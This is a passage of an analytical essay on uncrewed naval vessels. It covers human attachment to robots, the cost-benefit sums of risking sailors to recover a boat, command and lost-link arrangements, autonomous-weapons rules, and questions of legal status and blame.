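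Riddoch and Cross (2021), in *Hit the Robot on the Head With This Mallet*, tested this inference by asking people why they had hesitated. Participants in Glasgow spent about ten minutes with Pepper, a humanoid robot 120 centimeters tall. They drew it, watched it pretend to play the saxophone and answered its questions about a shopping list, while an experimenter behind a screen chose its lines. Later, the experimenter gave each participant safety goggles and a metal mallet, explained that this Pepper would break but be easy to repair, and asked them to hit it hard on the head once. The experimenter stopped participants once they stood up to do it.

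Most people stood up within 25 seconds. Of the 65 people whose interviews Riddoch and Cross analyzed, only three refused to hit the robot. Many gave several reasons for hesitating or not wanting to hit it.

| What participants mentioned | Number of 65 |
|---|---|
| Taking in an unexpected instruction | 30 |
| Breaking something expensive | 25 |
| Waste or needless destruction | 19 |
| Surprise at the mallet, such as its weight | 18 |
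| A feeling of connection to the robot | 16 |
| Worry about how the robot might react | 13 |
| Working out how to do the most damage | 7 |

Measuring the delay would therefore not have distinguished a person who felt sorry for Pepper from one who was planning the best way to smash it. A short delay is no more informative, because 37 people said they did not want to hit the robot but thought the experiment required it. Sailors are at least as used to following instructions as laboratory volunteers, so an operator might promptly send a favorite boat to its destruction even if doing so made them miserable.

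Empathy still seems to play some part. Riddoch and Cross cite an experiment by Darling and colleagues in which people with more empathic concern took longer to hit a small robot bug. Some participants in Glasgow may also have preferred to talk about the robot's cost because it sounded more sensible than friendship with a machine.

The ten people who most clearly described a bond with Pepper did not differ significantly from the others in age, gender, empathy, attitudes toward robots or general tendency to anthropomorphize. With so few people, the comparison could have missed a moderate difference, but it suggests a navy would have difficulty screening out operators who will become attached.

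Wen's experiment is less open to this problem because it compared two groups. Worry about losing an expensive or useful robot should have affected both groups, so it can't easily explain why participants protected the personified robot more. But they may have taken the back story as a hint that the game would reward them for keeping the robot safe. The researchers could have tested this by giving some participants an equally long story about the robot's price and technical history.

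### The soldier who ran for a robot

The best-known example of someone risking their life for a robot appears in Live Science's *Real Soldiers Love Their Robot Brethren*. Peter Singer, the writer on military robots, described a bomb-disposal soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a disabled robot. The article does not give the soldier's name, the unit or the date. American Scientist repeated the story but also relied on Singer, so the retellings count as one secondhand account.

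Even if the run happened as Singer described it, the soldier may not have done it out of affection. Live Science also reports that Iraqi insurgents captured robots for their own use, so leaving one behind could have armed the enemy. The soldier may also have wanted the robot for the next bomb. In McCullough (2012), *Walking the 'lonely walk.' Who is EOD?*, a member of a bomb-disposal company in Afghanistan explains that if the robot breaks down, "I have to put that bomb suit on and go down there."

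Money might have mattered too. Brookings' *Robots at war* puts the price of one destroyed PackBot, a common bomb-disposal robot, at $150,000. Its team took the loss hard, but the team's chief petty officer was glad that "when a robot dies, you don't have to write a letter to its mother."

To tell whether attachment caused the run, we would need to know whether the soldier would have done the same for another team's robot. The story has lasted because the behavior is surprising, which suggests it was also rare.

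### When to send sailors after a boat

An invented case shows how much attachment could matter. An uncrewed boat worth $1 million has lost power near a hostile coast. Four sailors could try to tow it back, with a 40 percent chance of success, but each would face a 1 percent risk of death.

To compare the two, we need to put a price on the risk. American regulators use the "value of a statistical life", which is based on what people will pay for small reductions in danger. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to reduce their own risk of death by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation now recommends that figure for analyses with a base year of 2025, up from $13.2 million for 2023.

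Expected loss of life = 4 × 0.01 × $14.2 million = $0.568 million

Expected value saved = 0.40 × $1 million = $0.40 million

The officer should leave the boat, because the expected loss of $0.568 million is greater than the expected value saved, $0.40 million. But an officer who is attached to the boat and values it at 1.5 times its price would put the expected value saved at $0.60 million and send the sailors. The decision changes once the officer values the boat at more than 1.42 times its price (0.568 divided by 0.40). At a rounder $13 million per life, the expected loss would be $0.52 million and the decision would change at 1.3 times the price.

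In 25 such missions, the navy would expect to recover ten boats and lose one sailor.

Attachment can also bias the estimates. An officer who badly wants the boat back may sincerely believe that the tow has a 60 percent chance of success when the real chance is lower, or that the risk to each sailor is half what it is.

| Officer's view | Expected loss of life ($ million) | Expected value saved ($ million) | Result |
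|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 0.568 | 0.40 | Leave the boat |
| Values the boat at 1.5 times its price | 0.568 | 0.60 | Send the sailors |
| Thinks success is 60% likely | 0.568 | 0.60 | Send the sailors |
| Thinks each sailor's risk is 0.5% | 0.284 | 0.40 | Send the sailors |

Optimistic estimates are harder to catch than an inflated valuation. An officer who valued a $1 million boat at $1.5 million would have to explain the figure, but nobody can easily prove that a tow had a 40 percent chance of success rather than 60.

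Wen's 12 percent measures how often people endangered a robot, not what they thought it was worth, so we cannot use it to estimate how much more an attached officer would value a boat. A small bias would change only close decisions. In this example, an officer who overvalued the boat by 12 percent, or even by 40 percent, would still leave it.

This kind of sum leaves out a good deal. The Department of Transportation uses its figure to evaluate some proposed regulations, where a small risk is spread over people who can't be identified in advance. The officer knows these four sailors and can order them to go, regardless of what compensation they would accept for the risk. The sum also treats a 4 percent chance of losing one sailor as equal to a 1 percent chance of losing all four, although sailors in one small boat are more likely to be lost together. It omits injuries, the price of the recovery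 boat, and how the rest of the crew would feel about an officer who risked their shipmates for a machine.

Other omitted factors favor recovery. The enemy might learn from the boat's sensors or codes, and replacing the boat could take months. Such effects can be large, as in the case of the soldier under fire. Even if success were certain, the $150,000 price of a PackBot would justify only about a 1 percent risk of death, and a run under machine-gun fire may well be riskier. But if losing the robot meant that a technician had to walk up to the next bomb, with a 2 percent risk of death, avoiding that walk would be worth $284,000, nearly twice the robot's price. Saving the robot and avoiding the walk would together justify a risk of about 3 percent.

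If the stranded boat were one of the Navy's $40 million medium vessels, a 40 percent chance of saving it would be worth $16 million. By this arithmetic, an officer with no attachment to it could accept a 28 percent risk of death for each of the four sailors. Few captains would give that order to save property. A navy that wants to protect sailors therefore can't simply tell officers to ignore their feelings and go by the price, because following that rule for an expensive vessel can put a recovery crew in much more danger than fondness for a cheap one would.

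### Arguments over human-like machines

Mamak and Kowalczewska (2023), in *Military robots should not look like a humans*, argue that a human-like design would undermine the main reason for using robots in war, which is to save lives. Their first concern is mistaken identity. If some of the human-looking figures on a battlefield are robots that are deadly at close range, soldiers have a reason to fire from far away, when they are least able to tell a robot from a person. Someone who deliberately shot a civilian could also claim to have mistaken them for a robot.

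A similar problem could arise at sea, where a lookout several miles away may not be able to tell whether a small boat has anyone aboard. Crews used to destroying uncrewed boats might fire more readily on a boat that turns out to be carrying fishermen.

Mamak and Kowalczewska's other concern, the "patient threat", is that people will treat a robot as something that can suffer, and so will hesitate to sacrifice it or will risk lives to save it. They cite an experiment by Nijssen and colleagues in which participants could save a group of people by sacrificing one individual, either a human, a human-like robot or a machine-like robot. Some hesitated to sacrifice a robot. The dilemmas were imaginary, and for military examples Mamak and Kowalczewska rely partly on poorly documented stories of robot funerals. They admit that a plain design would limit attachment but not end it, because soldiers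 also become attached to robots that look nothing like people.

*I saw it on YouTube*, a study of 160 people's reactions to online videos of robots, suggests why. Unexpectedly human-like abilities seemed to be a stronger sign of a mind than a human-like appearance. Appearance may have attracted more compassion. Designers can avoid making an uncrewed vessel look human, but it still needs abilities, such as navigating around a tanker, that may lead people to see a mind in it.

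Cappuccio, Galliott and Sandoval (2021), in *Mapping Meaning and Purpose in Human-Robot Teams*, doubt that armed forces could suppress anthropomorphism entirely or would benefit from doing so. Soldiers and machines may have to coordinate within seconds. People are used to reading each other's behavior in terms of goals, and can read a machine's behavior the same way. An officer who sees Seahawk slow down and thinks "it wants to let the tanker pass" can plan the next move faster than one who has to work out what the navigation software is doing.

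This shortcut can mislead, because Seahawk may have slowed for a false radar echo. Cappuccio and colleagues' argument is mainly philosophical, and they say the empirical work has only just begun. They accept that anthropomorphism can be dangerous and want designers to monitor it.

The two papers conflict less if people can attribute goals to a machine without becoming attached to it. The interviews in Glasgow suggest they can. Of the 65 participants, 33 described Pepper as a social presence or as having a gender, emotions or the ability to feel pain, but only 16 felt a connection to it. Nine of those 16 called the shopping-list conversation important. A navy could therefore let a vessel signal its intended course clearly but leave out small talk, which does little for coordination.

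James Johnson, who studies military AI at the University of Aberdeen, sees both benefits and dangers in anthropomorphizing machines. *Finding AI Faces in the Moon and Armies in the Clouds* (Johnson, 2023) draws on a theory that people anthropomorphize more when human traits come easily to mind as an explanation, when they badly need to understand what something will do, and when they are lonely. All three could apply to a sailor on a long night watch with a talking program. Johnson acknowledges that much of the argument is speculative because most of the research concerns civilians.

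Johnson (2024), in *Is there a Human in the Machine?*, adds that soldiers might come to think their AI "teammates" deserve more protection than human enemies. After a sea battle, for example, a captain might have only one boat to send to either enemy sailors in the water or a damaged uncrewed vessel. The laws of war require navies to take all possible measures to rescue shipwrecked people, including enemies, so sending the boat to the vessel first would be a worse mistake than paying too much for a tow.

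Johnson reports that human-like assistants also seem more intelligent and credible. That might help an officer accept good advice, but it could also make bad advice more persuasive, since a friendly voice does not make a program more accurate.

### Ways to limit the effects of attachment

Plain design is the cheapest remedy for attachment, but it may not be enough. A navy can give its boats numbers instead of names and keep chatty voices out of their software. However, the robots that bomb-disposal teams named and mourned were already plain machines on tracks, and the Air Force Academy experiment influenced people with a story. Crews make up their own stories, and events supply others, such as one Corsair's rescue of two helicopter crew members. Putting that boat in a museum might be wiser than asking its operators to fill it with explosives.

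Rotating operators among boats would give them less time to bond with any one boat. They would also learn less about each boat's quirks, such as a radar that loses small targets in rain. This would matter little for new, nearly identical boats and more for old ones with a history of repairs. A navy might reasonably rotate operators of boats it expects to use up, and leave the same team with each boat it expects to keep for years.

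Training could teach operators through experience that a machine is replaceable. In an exercise, they might lose the boat they had used for weeks and receive an identical one the same afternoon. Johnson recommends educating troops about the benefits and risks of anthropomorphism, but a lecture alone seems unlikely to do much, because the operators Carpenter studied already knew that their robots were machines.

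Such training could also make officers too ready to abandon a machine. If the risk to each of the four sailors in the earlier example were 0.5 percent, the expected loss of life would be valued at $0.284 million, and recovering the boat would be worthwhile by the same arithmetic. An officer trained only on cases where abandoning the boat is right would still leave it. As with training on bad advice, exercises should therefore include both kinds of case, here those where the boat should be recovered and those where it should be abandoned.

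Rules set in advance look more promising, because people who have never seen the boat can write them. In the original example, the highest acceptable risk is $0.40 million divided by the $56.8 million value of four lives, or about 0.7 percent per sailor. Nobody at sea can measure a risk that precisely, so planners would have to turn the limit into conditions an officer can check. They might forbid recovery within range of enemy guns or above a certain wave height. A separate limit on risk to life that applied whatever the vessel costs would prevent the absurd result for the $40 million vessel.

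Written conditions would stop an officer from inflating the boat's value and leave less room for optimism about the danger. They would also help prevent the opposite mistake of holding a machine back from danger. A rule could require officers to send an uncrewed boat first into a suspected minefield and to record a reason if they send people instead. Exceptions are harder to write because attachment can influence how officers apply them. If officers may recover a boat that carries secret equipment, an attached officer has a motive to claim that the equipment is secret. Planners could reduce the need for such exceptions by making it possible to erase a boat's data or sink the boat remotely.

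Another idea is to accept that people will bond with machines and encourage them to bond with the software rather than the boat. Sailors would work with the same program for years as it moved from one boat to the next. They would keep a copy before a one-way mission, so that the explosion destroyed the boat but not the program they had grown fond of. This might work well for a talking program, since people who become attached to one seem to care mostly about its manner.

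Attachment to the program rather than the boat might work less well if the boat is silent. The technician who mourned Scooby-Doo wanted the same hardware back. Losing the boat would also mean losing anything the program had learned since its last backup, which would give an attached crew another reason to attempt a recovery. The crew might also resist updates to the program or play down its faults, and the resulting harm to safety could outweigh the benefit of any boats the bond saved.

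None of these remedies has been properly tested. Researchers could test several of them cheaply in a simulation like TEAMMATE. They could tell some players that a copy of the robot's program would return after the robot was destroyed, give others a fixed rule about when to risk the robot, and count how often players in each group did the dangerous work themselves.

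## Command of vessels with nobody aboard

Someone must apply the rules about when to risk a boat, and on a crewed ship the captain does this. The officer in command of an uncrewed vessel may be aboard another ship or at a base in California, and may go for hours without receiving a message from it.

### Squadron, operator and strike group

In the US Navy, squadrons ashore prepare uncrewed vessels for other people to use. Squadron 1, at Port Hueneme in California, looks after medium vessels, and Squadron 3 is in San Diego. Each has several divisions, often with a lieutenant in command. Alfaro (2026) reports in *Commanders of Unmanned Surface Vessel Divisions 31, 32, 33 Assume Command* that three lieutenants took over Squadron 3's new divisions in January, and that the admiral at the ceremony told them to "be accountable".

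Officers take these commands early in their careers. *Unmanned Surface Vessel Division 12 Holds Assumption of Command Ceremony* (Davidson, 2026) reports that the lieutenant who took over Division 12 in May had previously been a destroyer's fire control officer. A destroyer's captain usually has about a decade more experience. Division commanders also have to work out tactics for vessels that nobody has used in a fleet before. According to Davidson's earlier article, *Commander of Unmanned Surface Vessel Division 12 concludes early command tour* (2026), the division's first commanding officer ran two vessels, Ranger and Sea Hunter, and supported the trials of Defiant, a ship designed never to carry a crew.

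An enlisted sailor may be at the controls. The Navy photo caption *Theodore Roosevelt Carrier Strike Group Trains with Unmanned Surface Vessel* (Plummer, 2026) describes a robotics warfare specialist from Division 13 steering Seahawk by remote control from nearby, five days after the vessel joined the operational fleet in April.

Once a vessel joins a strike group, the admiral in charge decides what it is for. Seapower (2026), relaying the builder's account, describes Seahawk as working within the Roosevelt group's command-and-control framework. It is less clear how much practice the group had. The Straits Times reports that Roosevelt personnel operated Seahawk during the summer's Rim of the Pacific exercise, but according to Seapower, Sea Hunter was the only medium uncrewed vessel in that exercise.

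Control can also come from another ship. In late 2023 the US Navy tried controlling four vessels in the Western Pacific both from an operations center at Port Hueneme and from a ship in the region. In a British demonstration, uncrewed Rattler boats escorted two ships playing foreign warships and sent camera and sensor data to the experimental ship Patrick Blackett (Royal Navy, 2025). The admiral's remarks in Defense Daily's *Caudle* suggest that the US Navy's planned new frigate may specialize in controlling uncrewed vessels.

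The Navy assigns unmanned surface vessels to the surface force, underwater vehicles to the submarine force and drones to the aviators, although most missions need a mixture. Admiral Daryl Caudle, the Chief of Naval Operations, is dissatisfied with this arrangement, which he calls the "unmanned dilemma". Breaking Defense's *Navy weighs creating robotic autonomous systems commander amid unmanned push* (2026) reports a proposal to add a robotics commander to the strike group's staff, alongside the officers who direct air defense, strikes and the fight against ships and submarines. The idea was about two weeks old in February, according to DefenseScoop's *Navy exploring options to solve its 'unmanned dilemma'* (2026).

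The Pentagon has since added another body, an Autonomous Warfare Command, which the defense secretary announced on September 30 and which would build and provide autonomous systems for all the services (The Straits Times, *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*). Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported on December 2 that officials had only just received deadlines for setting it up. If the command only builds and provides systems, it will change who supplies Seahawk's successors without changing who sends them into a strait.

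### One order, from admiral to vessel

The Navy has disclosed little about Seahawk's work with the Roosevelt group, so the following order is invented. The posts and the vessel's abilities are real. An admiral wants to know whether a submarine is waiting in a strait 80 miles ahead.

1. The admiral gives the task to the sea combat commander, the officer who directs the fight against ships and submarines.
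2. The sea combat commander decides to send Seahawk rather than a helicopter or destroyer. The order names a search area and a deadline, and says when the vessel may use its radar.
3. On the controlling ship, the officer responsible for Seahawk turns this into waypoints, areas to avoid and instructions for what to do if contact fails. A robotics specialist enters them and sends them over the radio link.
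4. Seahawk's software chooses the course and speed. When a fishing boat crosses ahead, the vessel gives way without asking anyone.
5. The sonar data comes back to the controlling ship. If it sounds like a submarine, the question of what to do goes back up to the sea combat commander.

The machine makes the decisions in step 4 and people make the rest. Steve Prest, writing about British uncrewed vessels, considers dividing decisions this way the hardest part of the enterprise, harder than building the boats. Prest describes one option in which the onboard computer makes the decisions that a coxswain, the person who steers a boat, would otherwise make.

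A crewed ship with the same task would have a captain aboard who could object, perhaps by reporting that the strait was full of fishing nets and suggesting another route. With Seahawk, any objection has to come from the people in step 3, who are looking at a screen 80 miles away. *The Royal Navy's future Large Uncrewed Surface Vessels and the cultural obstacles* (Bell, 2026), an Australian naval officer's article for the British site Navy Lookout, gives an example of what they might miss. Driving a hull straight into heavy seas can look efficient on a chart, but a sailor aboard would hear the waves slamming and know that the ship was under strain. Bell suggests occasionally sending remote operators to sea. Motion sensors and microphones in the hull would be a cheaper supplement, although somebody would still have to learn what the sounds meant.

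### When the radio link fails

An enemy may jam the link to Seahawk, or the strike group may switch off its own radios to avoid detection. Seahawk can try another communications path, but if every path fails, it can follow only its last orders and any instructions its operators gave it for a loss of contact.

| Instruction | Advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on with the task | Jamming does not stop the mission | The orders may be out of date |
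| Go to a meeting point | A crewed ship can recover the vessel | An enemy can follow it there |
| Stop and wait | It is easy to find | Somebody else may find it first |

Some states have seized vessels with nobody aboard. In December 2016 a Chinese naval ship picked up an American underwater glider off the Philippines while the ship that had launched it was nearby, and kept it for five days. In 2022 Iranian ships twice seized American sail-powered drone boats and later returned them.

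Predictable instructions also help the commander know where the vessel is. Suppose it can make 14 knots and has been silent for six hours. It could be anywhere within 84 nautical miles of its last known position, an area of about 22,000 square nautical miles. But if the commander knows it is following a set route, and its speed is off by at most 10 percent, it should be within about eight nautical miles of its expected position. A vessel that is free to improvise loses some of this advantage. A navy might therefore want to give a vessel less freedom when it is out of contact, even though that is when it most needs autonomy.

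Weapons are subject to a stricter rule. The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) does not apply to unarmed platforms, so it did not cover Seahawk as delivered. Any missiles put aboard would fall under the directive, including its general requirement for human judgment. If communications fail, semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms must also not select and attack targets that an authorized operator had not already selected.

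Suppose an operator sends an explosive boat to attack a submarine beside a pier and loses the link a mile from the target. The rule allows the boat to finish the attack, because a person chose that target, but not to turn toward a more valuable submarine that it detects on the way. However, a target that was lawful when the operator chose it may have a hospital boat alongside an hour later. An operator can reduce this danger by setting an expiry time on the permission to attack.

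The directive also allows autonomous weapons, which select targets by themselves, though most need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. It therefore does not ban an uncrewed vessel that hunts for targets while out of contact, but the Pentagon's leaders, not a lieutenant at Port Hueneme, would decide whether to have one.

This may change soon. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* dates the memorandum to June 5, which put the deadline in early September, but the 2023 version still appears to be current. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, published while the update was pending, argues for tighter definitions because people routinely confuse semi-autonomous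 weapons with autonomous ones that an operator supervises. This confusion matters for a vessel that has lost its link, because an operator who cannot reach the vessel is no longer supervising it.

### When the controlling ship is lost

If a missile kills a destroyer's captain, the executive officer takes over. The executive officer is already aboard, knows the plan and can see what is happening. An uncrewed vessel has nobody aboard to take over. When its controlling ship sinks, the console, the codes and the people who knew what the vessel was doing are lost together.

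*Concept of Operations for USVs* (Cregge, 2023) proposed that each group of uncrewed vessels have a small crew living on a nearby warship. The crew would board the vessels to take them through dangerous or narrow waters, then return to the warship. Under this plan, a missile that hit the warship could kill both the remote controllers and the only people trained to take over by hand. An uncrewed vessel may also need the warship for fuel. The Maritime Executive reports that the destroyer USS Chafee practiced refueling Seahawk at sea before the deployment.

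That deployment led Shephard to ask who commands uncrewed systems when the "mothership" goes down, and the Navy has not answered publicly. The arrangements it tested in 2023 suggest that command could pass to another ship in the group or to the operations center ashore. A shore center would survive the battle, but it depends on long-distance links that an enemy will try to cut. Caudle told a conference in Venice in October that what had worked for Ukraine would be much harder across 5,000 nautical miles of the Pacific. The Lowy Institute's *Uncrewed and untested* makes a similar point about large vessels in waters where both sides are jamming, and argues that experiments have not yet solved the problem.

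Whoever takes over needs working equipment, the authority to use it and some knowledge of the vessel's last orders. A navy can settle the authority beforehand with a written list of successors. It must also ensure that the vessel accepts orders from only one of them at a time. Otherwise, the crews of two ships might send conflicting orders, or each might assume that the other had control, as happened among crew at different consoles on one bridge in the John S. McCain collision. Until a successor makes contact, the vessel will follow its instructions for a failed link. The officer who gave those instructions may be dead by then, which is a good reason to write them more carefully than a routine setting.

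### The case for keeping them apart

A navy could avoid part of this problem by tying uncrewed vessels less closely to crewed ships. *Analysis indicates US Navy should shift from teaming manned and unmanned force* (Fabey, 2026) reports on war games that the Hudson Institute ran with the Navy. Bryan Clark, who presented the findings, said that teaming concepts "suboptimise both the manned and unmanned components".

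Clark's main example is stealth. A submarine working with an uncrewed vessel stays hidden only if that vessel is equally hard to detect. A stealthy vessel with enough range to set out from far away would be complicated and expensive, so the Navy could buy fewer of them and would be less willing to lose one. Teaming would therefore remove the main reason for leaving people off the vessel. Clark wants the Navy to develop more operations that use uncrewed systems alone.

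The argument is weaker for a carrier group, which an enemy can find anyway. Clark accepts that a medium vessel could usefully carry extra missiles for one, which is close to Cregge's case for teaming. Cregge calculated that the surface fleet would lose 788 missile launch cells, almost 9 percent of its total, by the end of 2027 as old cruisers retired, and proposed replacing those cells by surrounding each crewed warship with uncrewed missile carriers. The crewed ship would protect the uncrewed vessels and send people across when something broke.

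Fabey's article gives no results from individual games, so it doesn't show how much worse the mixed forces did or how the players modeled a broken radio link. Janes reported that the games took place over three years, and Clark expected to publish a full analysis by the end of September. The Navy did not wait for that analysis and had Seahawk at sea with the Roosevelt within about six weeks of Fabey's article. Separating the forces would also make command harder in one respect, because a vessel with no crewed ship nearby relies even more on distant links and on the instructions it carries.

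### Whether a warship needs people aboard

Article 29 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea defines a warship as a ship that belongs to a state's armed forces, bears marks showing its nationality, is commanded by a commissioned officer, and has a crew under regular armed forces discipline. The United States has not joined the convention, but states generally accept this definition as customary law, which binds them even if they haven't joined the convention.

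Foreign authorities may not board or seize a warship in peacetime. In war, a warship may attack, lay mines, enforce a blockade, and stop and search merchant ships. An auxiliary, a state-owned support ship under a civilian master, has the same peacetime immunity but none of these wartime rights. If Seahawk is not a warship, an American admiral could probably still use it as a sensor, but would have a much weaker legal case for using it to stop a suspicious freighter.

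The plain reading of Article 29 counts against uncrewed vessels, because it describes a ship "manned by a crew", which for centuries meant people on board. The convention's negotiators did not have ships without crews in mind. Some commentators therefore want a new legal category. They also point out that classing a machine as a ship imposes duties, such as showing proper lights at night, and that developers might design around the definition to avoid them.

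Cheema and Sarandinaki (2024), US Navy lawyers writing in a personal capacity, defend the opposite reading in *The Warship's Remote Operator*. They trace the wording to a 1907 Hague convention on turning merchant ships into warships. States at the time feared a return of privateers, private ships that fought for profit. The requirements for an officer and a disciplined crew made sure that a state controlled each armed ship and answered for it. On this view, the crew's location doesn't matter. A lieutenant ashore can be court-martialed as easily as one on the bridge, so the purpose of the rule is still met.

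This is a good argument for why the rule exists, but it is easier to accept for a vessel under remote control than for one out of contact. A submarine that has been silent for a week is still under command because its captain is aboard, whereas nobody can command Seahawk while its link is down. Cheema and Sarandinaki reply that the commander is whoever the state appoints, and that how closely this person supervises the vessel depends on how much risk is acceptable. This keeps someone responsible, but "command" then means little more than being formally responsible for the vessel.

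American practice follows the wider reading. The Navy's handbook on the law of naval operations, last updated in 2022, states that there is "no requirement the commanding officer or crew be physically on board". The squadrons fit this position, with commissioned officers in command and enlisted sailors at the controls. When China took the glider in 2016, the Pentagon called it a "sovereign immune vessel", while China's defense ministry called it an unidentified device. One navy's handbook does not create customary law, which requires general practice that states accept as binding. Britain is still working through the matter. Speakers at a 2026 conference listed problems the Royal Navy would have to solve before crewed and uncrewed vessels could hunt submarines together (UK Defence Journal, *Hybrid ASW push raises command, comms and legal challenges*, 2026).

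Civilians complicate the American position, because a vessel with a civilian aboard may have a weaker claim to be a warship than a vessel with nobody aboard. During the 2023 voyages, Ranger and Mariner each reportedly had a civilian master on the bridge, with orders to observe and to interfere only if absolutely necessary. News reports also described a red button that would stop the vessel and hand control to the person aboard. Cheema and Sarandinaki think this could make such a vessel an auxiliary, since a civilian could overrule the officer who was supposed to be commanding it.

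None of these readings makes the software a member of the crew. Under all of them, the machine is the ship, and its legal crew, if it has one, is the lieutenant and the sailors who control it from elsewhere.

### The code for merchant ships

Merchant shipping faces the same question about the master. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that regulates shipping, has spent several years on a code for "maritime autonomous surface ships". The IMO distinguishes four degrees of autonomy.

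| Degree | Who controls the ship | Sailors aboard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The crew, with automated help | Yes |
| 2 | People elsewhere | Yes |
| 3 | People elsewhere | No |
| 4 | The ship's own software | No |

According to Cheema and Sarandinaki, an IMO working group set out in April 2023 that every ship should have a human master who is responsible for it, however autonomous the ship is. Neither the master nor anyone else needs to be aboard, but the master should always have the means to intervene. One master may be responsible for several ships at once.

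Under the timetable the IMO adopted in 2025, a voluntary code for autonomous cargo ships was due in May 2026, followed by a period of gathering experience with it. A mandatory version would follow by 2030 and take effect in 2032. For the rest of this decade, a shipowner's duties will therefore depend mostly on the country where the ship is registered.

The code is for merchant ships, but it bears on the argument over Article 29. The convention that contains Article 29 also requires every ship to be in the charge of a properly qualified master and officers. If most of the world's governments agree that a master in an office can satisfy this requirement for a container ship, they will find it harder to insist that a naval officer must be aboard a patrol vessel. They could still insist on it because naval vessels, unlike container ships, may fire missiles.

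Unlike merchant operators, for whom lost contact with a ship is a fault to repair, naval commanders may cut the link deliberately to keep an enemy from tracing it. They then cannot intervene until they restore the link. A navy that adopted the merchant rule as written could hardly send an uncrewed vessel anywhere dangerous.

### Who answers for the result

If a frigate runs aground, its captain's career is effectively over, even if the captain was asleep. Bell thinks this harsh rule is one reason naval officers are so careful, but doubts that it can survive the move to uncrewed vessels. If an uncrewed vessel hits a fishing boat, the fault could lie with the remote operator, the software engineer or the commander who gave the order.

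Philosophers call this problem a responsibility gap. Andreas Matthias introduced the term in 2004 for machines that learn, whose makers cannot fully predict what they will do. Robert Sparrow applied the idea to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). Sparrow argued that it would be unfair to blame a programmer for choices the machine made by itself, unfair to blame a commander who could not control those choices, and pointless to punish the machine. Sparrow concluded that it is wrong to use a weapon if nobody can justly be held responsible for the deaths it causes.

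Cheema and Sarandinaki deny that there is a gap. People decided to build the vessel, gave it a purpose, set its limits and launched it. This shows that people were involved at every stage, but not that any of them did something wrong. A vessel could run down a ferry even if the engineer, the admiral and the operator had all done their jobs properly. A crewed ship whose rudder jams can also cause a collision without anyone being at fault. The law can deal with such cases, for example by making the state pay for the damage even if nobody was at fault.

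Naval custom assigns responsibility more bluntly, by naming someone in advance. The White House memorandum continues the custom, providing that commanders at every level "shall remain responsible and accountable" as AI develops. A navy is therefore more likely to blame the wrong person than to blame nobody.

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, described this danger in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, Elish argues, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame and so protect the technology and its makers. In one of Elish's cases, the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, operators took much of the blame, although a light on their panel had led them to believe an open valve was shut. The Army board arguably shifted blame in the same way when it wanted to reprimand a Patriot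 crew's director in 2003 for a shot that the system's settings had made almost automatic.

A lieutenant who commands a division of uncrewed vessels is at particular risk of becoming a crumple zone, blamed for accidents he or she could not have prevented. The usual rule, that the commander answers for any serious accident, suits a captain who has one ship, chose its watch officers and can walk to the bridge. Suppose, for illustration, that a lieutenant commands several vessels, and each has a 1 percent chance per month of a serious accident that its commander could not have prevented. Over an 18-month tour, the chance of at least one such accident is 17 percent for the commander of one vessel (1 − 0.99^18) and 84 percent for the commander of ten (1 − 0.99^180). If a serious accident always ended the commander's career, most commanders of ten vessels would lose theirs during the tour, however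 good they were at the job.

The Gettysburg captain's case was different, because investigators faulted a decision the captain had personally made. A fair inquiry into an uncrewed vessel's accident would need to establish whether the lieutenant made a similar mistake, such as setting the wrong limits, ignoring a known fault or failing to take over in time. If not, the inquiry should look at the people who approved the software. This requires a record of who chose each setting and which software version was running.

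### Does fear of blame hold commanders back?

Bell predicts that senior officers will fear being the first to lose a career over a glitch in a machine they could not touch, so they will write restrictive rules of engagement and keep the vessels in safe, minor roles. *Beyond Human Error*, from the Naval Postgraduate School's CRUSER research program, starts from the similar premise that commanders will avoid even advanced systems they don't trust if they remain responsible for the results.

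Neither Bell's opinion article nor CRUSER's statement, which introduces a research proposal, offers any data, and Bell hedges the prediction with "likely". The idea is plausible, but the events of 2026 only partly fit it. American commanders used Corsairs to rescue two people and to attack a naval base. According to The Maritime Executive, they also used underwater drones to clear mines from the Strait of Hormuz. Baird Maritime's *Autonomous missile platform tested during US Navy exercise* describes an uncrewed boat firing two missiles off Hawaii in coordination with the Roosevelt group. Officers who were keeping these machines out of trouble would not have done any of this.

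However, in most of these cases the machine was the main thing at risk, and commanders do not lose their posts for losing a boat that the navy bought as expendable. Fear of blame should have more effect where a mistake would hurt somebody else, as in a crowded strait or near an airliner. If Bell is right, commanders will readily send a vessel into a minefield but keep a hand on the controls whenever a ferry is near. Test pilots in the optionally piloted aircraft took a similar precaution during takeoff, but their own lives were at stake, so the comparison cannot separate fear of blame from fear of a crash.

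A vessel might also do less than it could for organizational reasons. GAO's June report attributed the Navy's trouble with robotic systems to leadership and organization. In his *Fighting Instructions*, quoted by DefenseScoop, Caudle acknowledges "doctrinal shortfalls, organizational seams and process gaps". A strike group commander who does not know what a vessel can do, or whom to ask for one, will leave it idle even if they are not afraid to use it.

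To separate these causes, researchers would need a comparison in which only the blame varied. They could ask officers to write standing orders for the same vessel and voyage, after telling half of them that they would answer personally for any software fault and the other half that the manufacturer would. Wider safety margins in the first group would support Bell. The Navy could also check its logs to see whether officers took control from their vessels more often after an inquiry punished a colleague.

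Even a clear result would not settle whether the caution was a mistake. A lieutenant might keep a vessel out of a strait because its radar loses small wooden boats, and would give the same order whether the worry was a court-martial or the safety of the fishermen.

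## Equipment, teammate or working animal

An officer who writes standing orders for an uncrewed vessel needs some idea of what will carry them out. Some researchers want officers to think of the vessel as equipment, and others as a teammate. A more recent proposal is to treat it like a military dog that works with a handler. The choice matters because each description comes with advice on how to build the machine, how to prepare its operators and whom to blame when it fails.

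### Equipment

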